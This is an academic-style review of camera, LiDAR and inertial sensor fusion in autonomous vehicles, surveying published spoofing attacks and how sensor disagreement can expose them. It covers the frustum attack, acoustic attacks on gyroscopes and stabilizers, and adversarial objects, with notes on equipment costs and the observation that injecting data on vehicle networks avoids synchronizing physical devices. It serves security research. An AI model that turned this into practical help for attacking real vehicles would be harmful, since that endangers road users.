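# Adaptive Fusion of Camera, LiDAR and Inertial Sensors Against Coordinated Spoofing

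## Three sensors and the ways of combining them

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of the world. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots depend on it because each sensor has gaps that another can fill. A common set consists of cameras, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) and an inertial sensor, or IMU, which measures the vehicle's rotation and acceleration. A computer uses their data to estimate how the vehicle is moving and what is around it.

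An attacker can corrupt sensor fusion by spoofing, for instance by firing laser pulses at a LiDAR that register as echoes from an obstacle. Fusion offers some protection, because a false reading from one sensor should conflict with the others. That protection weakens when the attacker falsifies several sensors so that their readings agree. Adaptive fusion, which weights each sensor by how reliable it currently appears, is an obvious candidate for a defence. But most published adaptive systems were designed for broken sensors and bad weather, and most spoofing detectors have been tested against a single falsified sensor, so neither body of evidence settles how adaptive fusion performs against a coordinated attack.

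### What each sensor measures and how it errs

A camera records light on a grid of pixels, each of which corresponds to a direction but does not record distance. In the pinhole model, the standard simplified description of a camera, a point at sideways position X and depth Z appears at image position x = f·X/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a person and a cut-out twice as tall, standing twice as far away, produce the same image. A single camera therefore provides good evidence of an object's type and direction but poor evidence of its distance. Darkness, rain and motion blur all degrade the image.

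LiDAR supplies the missing distance by emitting infrared pulses and timing their echoes. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t the round-trip time. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm. Good units are much more precise than that. The scanner in *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), a collection of driving recordings, is precise to ±2 cm at 50 m.

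LiDAR's bigger weakness is sparseness. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais et al., 2026) describes a test car whose main LiDAR has 128 beams and collects about 2.2 million points a second, or 220,000 per turn. If those beams were evenly spaced, a pedestrian 30 m away would return around 45 points, and one at 100 m about four. Dark surfaces absorb the pulses, mirror-like ones deflect them, and fog or snow scatters them. In a long, smooth tunnel, even accurate distances do not reveal how far the car has travelled, because every stretch of wall has the same shape. The paper's nine routes include such a tunnel, a farm road with dust clouds, and streets lined with snow banks. Many leading odometry and localization algorithms did markedly worse on the harder routes than on easy roads.

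An IMU contains gyroscopes, which measure the rate of rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration including the pull of gravity. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Cambridge textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes how a computer turns these readings into a position. It integrates the rotation rate to get the vehicle's orientation, uses that orientation to convert the measured acceleration to the ground frame, subtracts gravity, and integrates the result twice, first to velocity and then to position. Errors at each step carry into the next. For example, if a gyroscope error leaves the estimated orientation tilted by 0.1°, the gravity subtraction is slightly wrong and leaves a false sideways acceleration of about 0.017 m/s². The position is then off by 0.9 m after ten seconds and 31 m after a minute.

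How soon this happens depends on the price of the unit. The gyroscope on the Boreas car has a bias instability (the slow wander of its zero reading) of 0.1° per hour, so bias alone would take an hour to produce that tilt. Low-cost units drift significantly even over short periods, according to *A Robust Approach for LiDAR-Inertial Odometry Without Sensor-Specific Modeling* (2025). Calibration can remove some of the regular error beforehand. *Odyssey* (2025), a dataset for LiDAR-inertial odometry, describes a calibration that turns the unit at precisely known rates and corrects for bias, wrong scale, misaligned axes and temperature.

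The sensors also run at different rates. On the Boreas car, the camera and the LiDAR each deliver 10 frames a second, and the IMU delivers 200 readings. Other vehicles run cameras at 20 or 30 frames a second, LiDAR at 5 or 10, and IMUs at 100 to 300. At 20 m/s, a car covers two metres between LiDAR scans at 10 Hz and ten centimetres between IMU readings at 200 Hz.

### Ego-motion and object detection are separate jobs

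Fusion does two jobs with these data, and the inertial sensor has a full part in only one of them.

The vehicle must first estimate its own movement, or ego-motion. Doing so step by step is called odometry. Visual odometry tracks distinctive points from one image to the next, LiDAR odometry aligns successive point clouds, and inertial odometry integrates the IMU's measurements. All three produce a rotation and a displacement over some interval, so a computer can compare them directly. Usually, the IMU updates the estimate between readings from the slower sensors, which correct it. Gaona, Perez-Saura and colleagues (2026), in *Flight-Ready LiDAR-Inertial Odometry for Embedded Drone Platforms*, modified a system that had published its position only when a LiDAR scan arrived, ten times a second. Using the IMU between scans raised the output to a steady 200 Hz and kept it going through brief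 losses of LiDAR data. A vehicle that loses its other sensors for longer relies on dead reckoning, which continues the estimate from inertial or wheel data alone while the error grows.

A single moving camera cannot distinguish slow movement through a small scene from fast movement through a large one. The IMU's acceleration measurements supply the missing scale.

The second job is to detect objects such as other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The IMU gives no direct evidence for this, since a pedestrian 30 m away exerts no measurable force on the car. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, therefore lists the IMU as a localization sensor and cameras and LiDAR as perception sensors, although both also contribute to localization.

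Camera, LiDAR and inertial sensors all provide evidence of ego-motion, so if an attacker falsifies one, the other two can show which one is wrong. In a vehicle with only these sensors, object detection relies on just the camera and LiDAR. When the LiDAR detects a pedestrian and the camera does not, the disagreement alone does not reveal whether the LiDAR has picked up a phantom (an object that does not exist) or the camera has missed a real person. If an attacker falsifies both consistently, there is no third direct measurement of the object to contradict them. Showing that a method catches false motion therefore does not show that it catches phantoms, whatever sensors the vehicle carries.

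The IMU cannot confirm that a pedestrian exists, but it affects detection indirectly. A spinning LiDAR takes a tenth of a second to complete one turn, during which the car may move two metres, so the points in one scan are measured from slightly different positions. Software corrects for this using the car's estimated motion (ego-motion). *ROVR-Open-Dataset* shifts the points to the middle of the camera's exposure, using a pose that draws on the IMU 100 times a second. Some detectors also merge data from earlier moments after correcting it for the car's movement. An error in ego-motion can therefore smear or displace a real pedestrian's points.

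### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Engineers can combine camera and LiDAR data at several stages. Suppose a pedestrian 30 m ahead appears in the image and returns a few dozen LiDAR points.

Early fusion merges the measurements before the main network processes them. The software projects the pedestrian's points into the image, and each point takes the colour of the pixel it lands on, or each pixel takes a depth. PointPainting, a well-known method, first runs a network that labels every pixel, then attaches the label scores to the points, so the pedestrian's points carry a high score for "person". Reviewers classify PointPainting differently. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that many count it as early fusion and some place it between the levels, while *TriLICT* (2026) classifies it as feature-level fusion.

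Feature-level fusion, which *TriLICT* calls the dominant approach, gives each sensor its own network. Each network turns raw data into features, which are arrays of numbers that encode shapes, textures and other learned patterns. The system then combines the two sets of features, often on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the car. The pedestrian's image and LiDAR features fall into the same few cells, and a final network predicts from the combined features whether a person is there.

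In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector. The camera's detector outputs a box in the image with the label "pedestrian", the LiDAR's detector outputs a box in space, and the software projects the LiDAR box into the image and checks whether the two overlap enough. The review *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) credits this arrangement with robustness to partial sensor failure, but notes that it cannot use correlations between the two sensors' raw data or features. Much depends on how the system handles unmatched boxes. If it keeps only matched boxes, it discards a phantom in one sensor, but also a real pedestrian at night whom only the LiDAR detects.

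Late fusion helps detect attacks because it keeps two separate results that can be compared. Feature-level fusion combines the sensors' features before producing a result, so it has no separate results to compare unless its designers add an output for each sensor.

### How a LiDAR point finds its pixel

All of these methods rely on calibration to match LiDAR points to pixels. Intrinsic calibration determines each sensor's internal properties, such as the camera's focal length and lens distortion. Extrinsic calibration determines the rotation and offset between the camera and the LiDAR. To place a point in the image, the software rotates and shifts it into the camera's frame, then applies the pinhole formula.

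The result is only as accurate as the rotation. Heat, vibration and stress on the mountings change it, and *MambaFusion* (2026) cites studies in which calibration drifted by 0.5° to 2° in deployed systems. At 30 m, half a degree moves a point sideways by 26 cm, and two degrees by more than a metre, which puts the pedestrian's points on the wall beside him. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) notes that every such pipeline nevertheless assumes its transform is correct.

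To match a LiDAR point to a pixel, the system also needs both to come from the same moment. In the *STONE Dataset* (2026), recorded by an off-road robot, a circuit board triggers each camera as the rotating LiDAR beam reaches that camera's viewing direction. *4DLidarOpen* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea on a car and reports alignment within ±1.39 milliseconds, compared with a range of −6 to 7 milliseconds for the widely used Waymo Open dataset. When a car turns at 30° a second, a timing error of 7 milliseconds shifts the match by 11 cm at the pedestrian's distance, and an error of 1.39 milliseconds shifts it by about 2 cm. The software must also use the time at which a measurement was taken. If it uses the arrival time and the data arrive 30 milliseconds late, the error in the same turn is nearly half a metre, about the width of a person.

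Poor calibration and poor timing make sound sensors disagree. Any method that treats disagreement as a sign of attack has to contend with them.

### Fixed weights, attention weights and reliability weights

A fusion system must also set trust weights, which are the shares of influence that each sensor, or part of its data, has at a given moment.

Static fusion combines sensors using fixed weights based on an engineer's prior judgement. In a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for merging noisy measurements over time, the engineer assigns each sensor a covariance, a figure for how uncertain its measurements are. A larger covariance gives a sensor less influence. If one distance sensor's errors are typically half as large as another's, the filter gives the more accurate sensor 80% of their combined influence. The balance between the filter's own prediction and new measurements still changes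 over time, but as long as the covariances stay fixed, a camera covered in mud has as much influence as a clean one.

Attention is a neural-network operation that compares features and computes how strongly each input should contribute at each place or to each candidate object. The network learns these weights from the errors in its final detections during training. The weights depend on the content of the features, and no separate quantity records whether a sensor is working properly. Cao, Jaber and Yuan (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, call such learned weights "neither characterized nor auditable". They examined 400,000 objects in three driving datasets to find out which sensors had detected each one. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones, nearly six times the share for trucks. Camera-only detections peaked between 10 and 30 m, a range that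 designers usually assign to LiDAR. So the right weight depends on the object as well as its distance, and a network may or may not have learned this.

Fusion is adaptive only when it uses reliability weights, which depend on an explicit estimate of how sound each sensor's current data are. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues gives the example of a camera and a radar in a storm. The camera's readings repeatedly fall too far from the filter's predictions, so the system raises the camera's covariance and relies more on the radar. When the rain stops and the readings fit the predictions again, the camera regains its weight.

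Neural networks can do something similar. *SARFusion* (2026) estimates the reliability of the whole scene, combines that estimate with local evidence about each candidate object, and routes the candidate to a camera, LiDAR or fused branch. *RAF* (2026) trains a map of the image on an explicit signal of which regions the weather has damaged, whereas earlier methods learned their weights only through detection errors. Some of those earlier methods also computed a confidence map for the camera, so the line between adaptive fusion and attention is blurred. They count as adaptive, but on weaker grounds, because nothing in their training ensured that the map matched the actual damage.

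Without reliability weights, fusion can make perception worse. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which adding a corrupted sensor gives worse results than using one sound sensor alone. In tests without attacks on the sensors, sensor failures and calibration drift lowered leading systems' panoptic quality, a score for labelling a scene and separating its objects, by 5 to 16 points. Under sensor failure, a design that gave less weight to unreliable image features lost 1.2 points, while a strong baseline lost about 5.

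### Spoofing, faults and bad weather

Spoofing makes a sensor report specific false information by feeding it a false physical signal or feeding false data to its processing chain. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) classes spoofing as a sensor attack, along with jamming, which blinds a sensor. It separates these from adversarial inputs, which exploit a neural network's errors, and from backdoors hidden in a network during training.

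Coordinated spoofing falsifies two or more sensor streams so that their false readings agree. To fake a pedestrian, the attacker needs false LiDAR points at 30 m and a false figure in the image at the pixels where those points project. To fake ego-motion, the attacker would need to match a false IMU rotation with a corresponding shift in the camera image. Dazzling the camera while injecting unrelated LiDAR points attacks two sensors but is not coordinated, because it leaves a contradiction that a defence can detect.

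In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) simulated a combination of infrared laser and LiDAR spoofing. The attack produced high-confidence phantoms that single-sensor defences do not catch. The simulation is evidence about whether fusion software accepts matching false data, but not about how hard it is to produce such data on a road.

A loose bracket shifts every LiDAR point by the same angle and a worn gyroscope drifts, but neither fault is deliberate, and neither normally creates a matching error in another sensor. Correlated errors still don't prove an attack, because sensors on one vehicle share its clock and vibrations. Bad weather is harder to distinguish from an attack, since fog degrades camera and LiDAR together. However, fog mostly removes information and adds scattered noise, and it is very unlikely to produce the same false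 pedestrian in both sensors.

An attacker can also imitate a fault. Zhang and colleagues grade injected errors by intensity, and their lowest grade covers errors indistinguishable from benign faults. An adaptive system built for faults might still respond correctly to a single spoofed sensor by giving it less weight, without identifying an attack. But if two spoofed sensors agree, a system that judges reliability by agreement could reduce the weight of the one sensor that is still right.

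## Listing the attacks the system must face

Cross-checking depends on contradictions between sensors, so the most important features of an attack are how many sensors the attacker controls and whether the false readings match. The device that produces those readings matters less.

Most published attacks falsify only one sensor. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed, seven target a fusion system, and some still falsify only a single sensor. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world testing. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization and found that researchers had tried only four of them against fused sensors.

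### One sensor

A projector can put a false object into a camera's image. In *GhostImage* (2020), researchers projected light into a camera from a distance, and YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, reported a stop sign that did not exist. The same technique can make software misclassify a real object. At low resolution, the attack works better if the attacker knows which classifier the victim uses.

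False laser echoes can similarly make a LiDAR detect phantom objects. Newer units make this harder by varying the timing of their pulses or giving each pulse a recognizable signature. Zhang and colleagues also judge that phantoms closer than about five metres remain difficult to create, because a real car at that distance returns a dense cloud of points that the attacker would have to imitate. That limits the attack, since a car normally brakes hard only for something close. However, a phantom at medium range that appears to approach can make the planning software predict a collision if the attacker keeps it consistent over many frames.

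Cost is a minor obstacle for attackers. In *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, Xu, Han and colleagues put the price of attack equipment at more than $1,000 for lasers aimed at LiDAR, $100 to $1,000 for sound equipment used against inertial sensors, and under $100 for some light projectors used against cameras.

Ordinary fusion already handles much of this. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeated a known LiDAR attack against four camera–LiDAR networks, using recordings from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The attack added false cars to the point cloud without regard to the camera image. It often succeeded at close range against detectors that use LiDAR alone, but generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the fusion networks. The fourth, EPNet,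 did much worse, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even on untouched data.

The three resistant networks do not explicitly estimate sensor reliability, so a system can reject a lone, uncoordinated phantom without adaptive weights. A test in which adaptive fusion rejects such a phantom therefore shows little about what the weights contributed.

### One sensor falsified to fit another

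Hallyburton and colleagues then removed the contradiction between camera and LiDAR without attacking the camera. Every point on the camera's line of sight to a real car lands on that car's pixels, so false LiDAR points on the same line, nearer or farther than the car, match the image. Together, these lines form a pyramid with its tip at the camera, called a frustum, which gives the frustum attack its name.

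In one example, 20 false points led a fusion network to place a car seven metres behind its true position, although the real car, 25 m away, had returned 238 points. The car's size in the image would not necessarily expose the error. A car 1.5 m tall at 25 m has the same image height under the pinhole formula as a vehicle 1.92 m tall at 32 m, and 1.92 m is an ordinary height for a van.

The attack worked on all eight systems the team tried. Three used LiDAR alone, and the other five covered the main ways of combining it with a camera. Two of those five use camera detections to select LiDAR points, two merge features from both sensors, and the last, the open-source driving software Baidu Apollo, merges finished detections. Across more than 75 million simulated attacks on the seven systems other than Apollo, nearly every car between 15 and 40 m away was vulnerable to a phantom. At 35 m, the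 attacker could also make about half of the real cars vanish from the output of every network except EPNet.

Hallyburton and colleagues counted a car as vulnerable if any combination of number of points and distance they tried produced the phantom. These figures therefore measure whether a working attack exists. A single attempt is less likely to succeed, and its chance of success fell for cars closer to the victim.

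The team also rebuilt three published defences, since none had available code. CARLO rejects a detected object if many laser beams appear to pass through it, and it missed between 92% and 100% of frustum attacks. SVF gives each LiDAR point a confidence score based on the view from the front, and it missed about 90%. Shadow-Catcher checks whether an object leaves the gap in the point cloud that a solid body should. On the fusion networks, it missed between 58% and 91% of the attacks and wrongly rejected between 64% and 97% of real objects.

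All three of these defences examine only LiDAR data. A fourth, LIFE, compares camera and LiDAR data, so it is the closest of the four to what a fusion system would do. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run it. They argued that it would fail because it compares the two largely in the image plane, where the false points are consistent with the camera's view. LIFE's developers had already listed fake points behind or very near real objects as something it misses. The argument is persuasive, but the claim that the frustum attack defeats cross-sensor defences rests on it rather than on a test.

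Checking consistency over time did not stop the attack either. The team fed the false detections to a Kalman filter that tracks objects and discards measurements too far from its prediction. The filter accepted eight of the ten false detections, and after two seconds it predicted that a nonexistent car would hit the victim about a second later. In a separate test with simulated sensor data, Apollo braked hard for a phantom obstacle.

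The hardware evidence is more limited. The team steadily placed false points in line with a real car and moved them nearer and farther at will, but both the spoofing device and the victim's LiDAR were stationary. A dangerous attack requires a moving victim and a device that can keep aiming at it. However, the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's software, only a line of sight and the rough position of a real car.

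Stereo cameras, which measure distance from the shift between two side-by-side images, are also open to attack. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) shows that visual patterns can control how far away real obstacles appear to a stereo camera. On the ZED2, a popular commercial model, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and simulation extended the result to speeds of 40 km/h. Existing defences did not work, so the paper proposes a new one that looks for suspicious similarity scores when matching the two images.

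Their tests included a model that fuses stereo images with LiDAR, but the attack falsifies only the camera data. Giving the stereo camera and the LiDAR the same false distance would be fully coordinated spoofing.

### One physical cause that corrupts two sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used software to alter the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until both the camera network and the LiDAR network failed to detect it. An attacker then only has to leave the object on the road, whereas attacking the two sensors with two devices requires synchronizing the devices.

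Strictly speaking, such an object is an adversarial input rather than spoofing, since the laser returns true distances and the camera records real light. It belongs on the list because it also leaves the fusion system with two sources that agree and are both wrong.

Cao and colleagues tested three types of object in 100 KITTI scenes each, against the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. More than 90% of the attempts succeeded. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm also worked against others about 75% of the time. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. In physical tests, a car's LiDAR failed to detect a full-size printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the team tested camera and LiDAR together only in a miniature setup, where both failed to detect the object at 85–90% of the positions.

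In tests with a real car, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, used drones to hold two small boards near a parked car and hide it from LiDAR, camera and radar at once. The attack cut detection of the parked car from 97% of frames to 4% for LiDAR, from 99% to 7% for the camera and from 100% to 0% for radar.

The fused system missed the car in 90% of frames, even though a detection by any one sensor counted. Detection rose to 24% over the last stretch, from 10 m to 5 m, which may be too late to stop. The same approach also worked with boards disguised as advertising on the car. In both studies the attackers had full knowledge of the victim's software, and Zhu and colleagues could also choose the road.

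In one comparison, they simulated an earlier attack that places a printed object on a car's roof. The attack cut the camera's detection rate to 1% and the LiDAR's to 51%, but it didn't affect the radar, so the fused system still detected every car. However, a fusion rule that accepts an object detected by any one sensor would also accept a phantom from a single spoofed sensor.

A defence that compares finished detections cannot catch an object that every detector misses, because their outputs all show an empty road. Comparing the raw data might work better, since a board or a cone still returns laser points even if no network labels them.

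### Sound and the inertial sensor

Most low-cost inertial sensors contain a microscopic mass on springs, and the chip infers rotation or acceleration from how the mass moves. Sound at the right pitch can make the mass vibrate, and the chip then reports motion that is not happening.

Sound attacks on inertial sensors can also affect cameras. Many cameras contain an inertial sensor that measures shake and a mechanism that moves the lens to cancel it. *Poltergeist* (Ji et al., 2021) used sound to make the sensor report false shake, so the mechanism moved the lens unnecessarily and blurred the image. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the distortion is enough to mislead software that recognizes and tracks objects.

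*Poltergeist* uses one sound to corrupt the inertial sensor in a camera's stabilizer and, through it, the camera's images. A car estimates its ego-motion from a separate IMU, which the sound may not affect. In a vehicle that fuses camera, LiDAR and IMU data, the attack may therefore falsify only the camera stream.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to drones that film and follow a person. The camera hangs from a gimbal, a motorized mount that uses its own inertial sensor to keep the camera level. Sound made the gimbal drift in a chosen direction, and the drone's tracking software then switched to a different person. In simulations with two commercial gimbals and five tracking programs, the attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of trials. The drone switched to another person in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in 18.6%. Against a real commercial drone, on the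 bench and in flight, the overall success rate was 95.5%, although the attackers did not know what tracking software the drone used.

The attacker must first study an identical gimbal, and the most reliable version of the attack requires attaching a device to the drone. The scenes also had no other people or vehicles nearby.

In an attack like this, the image shows the camera swinging sideways, but an IMU fixed to the drone's body does not register a turn. A system that knows which way the gimbal is pointing could compare the two to check for this contradiction.

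Attacks on the vehicle's main IMU are older. Xu and colleagues cite work in which false inertial data destabilized and crashed a drone. Destabilizing a drone takes less skill than making its IMU report a particular false rotation, because small variations in the chip's sampling rate turn a steady tone into a fluctuating reading. Li and colleagues compare six earlier attacks and credit three with a consistent bias: WALNUT, demonstrated on a toy car; one on a smartphone; and KITE, which targeted the localization of a drone controller. Only attacks with a consistent bias could be used in a coordinated attack on ego-motion, because the false rotation has to match what the other sensors show.

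The surveys differ on how close an attacker must be to disrupt inertial sensors with sound. Xu and colleagues class these attacks as effective from more than five metres away. Zhang and colleagues say the attacks require close range and precise alignment, and that background noise, mounting and shielding all interfere. Some flight controllers also carry several IMUs that resonate at different frequencies, so one tone does not affect them all.

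Fusing the inertial sensor with others can also fail as a defense. In 2018, Nashimoto and colleagues showed in *Sensor CON-Fusion* that false signals could defeat a Kalman filter that estimates orientation from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer (an electronic compass). A filter should therefore not be trusted merely because it has several inputs. The result does not show that a filter with a camera and a LiDAR would fail in the same way, because those sensors respond to different physical signals and an attacker would need different equipment to attack them.

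### Camera and LiDAR falsified together

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated the attack that threatens cross-checking most directly, a false object that appears at the same place in the image and the point cloud. They added a car to 200 KITTI scenes and a pedestrian to another 200, each at a random plausible spot 20 to 40 m ahead. Each phantom consisted of an image patch, simulating an infrared projection, and a cluster of LiDAR points that projected onto the patch, simulating false LiDAR signals. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the right type of object at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

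The detector reported 176 of the 200 phantom cars (88.0%) and 166 of the 200 phantom pedestrians (83.0%), or 342 of 400 overall (85.5%). Its average confidence was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians. The median for pedestrians was also 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 would have removed about half of the reported pedestrians and cut the pedestrian success rate to roughly 42%.

Khan and Hasan's experiment does not show that the camera mattered, so it does not establish their conclusion that consistency between sensors is enough to compromise perception.

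The detector was PointPillars, which its developers published as a LiDAR-only network. Hallyburton and colleagues also list it as LiDAR-only, and Zhu and colleagues used it as the LiDAR half of their test system. Khan and Hasan call their detector an early-fusion pipeline and describe a design that, like PointPainting, first attaches image features to the LiDAR points. But they do not name the network that supplied the image features or report any result that depends on them.

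Khan and Hasan do not report two controls that would show whether the coordination matters. In the first, they would insert the same points, leave the image alone, and run the detector again. If the detector still reported about 85% of the phantoms, the image patch would have added nothing and the result would be another case of LiDAR spoofing. If the rate fell to 10%, most of the attack's success would have come from the coordination. In the second, they would put the patch and the points in different places to test whether alignment matters.

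The LiDAR points may have been mainly responsible for the result. Khan and Hasan attribute the lower rate for pedestrians to their sparser geometry in the LiDAR data. They also took their phantoms from objects in KITTI's training scenes. The standard training method for PointPillars pastes the points of labelled objects into other scenes, so a network trained that way should detect pasted cars.

The experiments also included no defence. Each phantom appeared in a single scene and never had to move plausibly from one frame to the next, and no check compared the camera and LiDAR data before the detector produced its output.

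They also built no hardware, as they acknowledge. An earlier survey by Khan and colleagues describes what the simulation omits. Filters on car cameras block most infrared light, sunlight and distance weaken a projected pattern, and too strong a beam saturates the camera. The attacker also has to align the two false signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels a metre in 50 milliseconds.

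The frustum attack provides better evidence that agreement between sensors is dangerous, because real fusion networks were tested both with and without a matching image. Three of the networks that Hallyburton and colleagues tested almost always rejected false points with no matching image, but were vulnerable when the points matched the image of a real car. The two results use different measures, so the size of the change is uncertain.

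### The attacks in one table, and the missing one

The table orders the attacks by what the attacker controls.

| What the attacker controls | Attack | What it achieves | Access it needs | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | *GhostImage* | A false or altered traffic sign | A projector that can reach the camera | Hardware |
| Stereo camera only | Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Real obstacles appear nearer or farther | A pattern in the cameras' view | Commercial cameras, a driving test and simulation |
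| Inertial sensor only | WALNUT, KITE and similar | False rotation or acceleration | A sound source near the sensor | Hardware, mostly small devices |
| LiDAR, falsified to fit the camera | Hallyburton and colleagues | A phantom, or a hidden or displaced car | Line of sight and the rough position of a real car | Data at large scale; hardware with the LiDAR and spoofer at rest |
| One object that fools camera and LiDAR | Cao and colleagues | The car fails to detect an obstacle | Full knowledge of the software; an object on the road | Data and simulation; LiDAR at full size, both sensors in miniature |
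| Objects that fool camera, LiDAR and radar | Zhu and colleagues | The car fails to detect a parked car | Full knowledge of the software; a chosen road | A full-size test car |
| One sound that disturbs a camera through its stabilizer | *Poltergeist*; Li and colleagues | Misread images; a drone follows the wrong person | Sound at the stabilizer; for drones, an identical gimbal and ideally a device on board | A smartphone; a commercial drone |
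| Camera and LiDAR, falsified together | Khan and Hasan | A phantom car or pedestrian | Two synchronized devices and an estimate of the sensors' calibration | Altered data only |
| Camera, LiDAR and inertial sensor, falsified together | None known | – | – | – |

None of the three surveys describes an attack that falsifies camera, LiDAR and inertial data together. Zhang and colleagues list joint camera–LiDAR attacks, and joint attacks on satellite positioning and the IMU, as under-explored, but they do not list a combination of camera, LiDAR and IMU. Zhu and colleagues defeated three sensors at once, but the third was radar rather than inertial.

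An attacker who wants to create a phantom pedestrian has little reason to spoof the IMU. Controlling all three sensors matters for attacks on ego-motion, which require falsifying much more data. To fake a one-degree turn, the attacker has to rotate the whole scene by one degree in both the image and the point cloud. Hallyburton and colleagues assumed an attacker could add at most 200 points, or about 0.1% of the 220,000 that the Boreas car's main LiDAR collects per rotation. This comparison overstates the difficulty, because published attacks on LiDAR localization need far less than a complete false scan. Still, no one has shown that a partial falsification could also stay consistent with a false image and a false IMU reading.

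An attacker may be able to achieve the same result with less effort by delaying a sensor's data instead of changing it, or by predicting the vehicle's real motion and making the false camera and LiDAR data match an IMU that is working correctly.

The gap in the literature exists partly because the research is difficult, and partly because the attack is. Khan and colleagues blame expensive equipment, simulators that cannot model physical attacks, and the shortage of teams that combine knowledge of signal processing, machine learning and car engineering. Zhu and colleagues call synchronizing separate attacks on camera, LiDAR and radar for long enough "almost mission impossible".

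That judgement concerns attackers outside the vehicle. The surveys by Xu et al. and Zhang et al. both exclude attacks through vehicle networks. An attacker who can change the data after it leaves the sensors doesn't need lasers or sound. They could use software to calculate matching camera, LiDAR and inertial data from one false path, without having to synchronize physical devices.

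## Measuring disagreement between camera, LiDAR and inertial data

Most of the attacks described so far leave a contradiction in the vehicle's data. To find it, a system computes residuals, which are the differences between one sensor's measurements and the values predicted from the other sensors or the motion model.

### Camera motion against inertial motion

Rotation is the easiest quantity to compare. Visual odometry estimates the camera's rotation between two images. The software subtracts the estimated bias from the gyroscope's readings and integrates them over the same interval to get a second estimate. It then uses the calibration to express both rotations in the same frame and multiplies one by the inverse of the other. The result is a small rotation, written as three angles, one for each axis. If the two sensors agree, these angles contain only noise.

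An accelerometer measures changes in velocity, so an IMU cannot predict how far a car moved in a tenth of a second without knowing its starting speed. *NIF-VIO* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a motion-tracking system for devices carried inside moving vehicles, avoids this problem by comparing displacements over two adjacent intervals. The unknown starting velocity contributes to both displacements, so the right combination of the two cancels it. The IMU data can therefore reveal a false change of speed but not a false steady speed.

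The software can also use the camera to test a motion estimate from another sensor. It takes points whose 3D positions it worked out from earlier images, moves them according to that estimate, and projects them into the new image with the pinhole formula. The reprojection error is the distance in pixels between each predicted point and the observed one. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a rotation error of 0.6° shifts predicted points near the centre of the image by about 10 pixels, and an error of 0.05° shifts them by less than one. A sideways position error of 20 cm shifts a point 20 m away by 10 pixels, but a point 100 m away by only two.

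Neither comparison shows which of the two sensors is wrong. Both also miss phantom objects, because a false pedestrian, for example, covers only a small part of the image, and motion-estimation software discards points that do not move with the majority.

Sensors that aren't being spoofed can also disagree badly. Shu and colleagues recorded data inside cars, subway trains and elevators, where the camera showed a motionless interior while the IMU measured the vehicle's acceleration. In the car recordings, ORB-SLAM3, a widely used odometry program, kept its position and orientation errors within 20 cm and 5° for 93% of the time when it used the cameras alone, but for 24% of the time when it also used the IMU. A car's own sensors can disagree in a similar but milder way when a passing bus fills most of the image.

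### LiDAR motion against inertial motion

The rotation residual works the same way for LiDAR odometry as for the camera. For displacement, the software can compare speeds, because LiDAR measures distance in metres. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack on LiDAR localization and a defence that checks the LiDAR's heading and speed against dead reckoning from inertial and wheel sensors, which false laser echoes cannot affect.

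The comparison works in the dark and exposes sudden jumps and unnatural stops. A phantom made of a few dozen points hardly changes how two scans align, so it leaves almost no residual. In a smooth tunnel, LiDAR data do not show how far the car has moved, so the software has to treat the LiDAR's estimate of displacement along the tunnel as highly uncertain, or it will raise a false alarm.

The two estimates are also not fully independent, because the IMU helps to correct each LiDAR scan for the car's movement. If a false gyroscope reading adds 0.6° during one scan, the correction misplaces the last points of that scan by 31 cm at a distance of 30 m. An attack on the IMU therefore distorts the LiDAR data too, and a test that assumes separate errors will misjudge how much the two estimates disagree.

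### Whether points and pixels describe the same object

Late fusion compares objects by checking whether each LiDAR detection overlaps a camera detection of the same type. This check exposes a LiDAR pedestrian where the image shows an empty road, but in a single frame it misses the frustum attack, whose false points are consistent with the image. Detecting that attack requires the camera to provide evidence of distance.

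The car's movement can be used to check the distance that the perception system reports for an object. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a detector for several kinds of sensor spoofing, assigns that distance to the image points inside the object's box. It then predicts where the points should appear as the car moves and measures the reprojection error. If the distance is false, the points should not appear where predicted.

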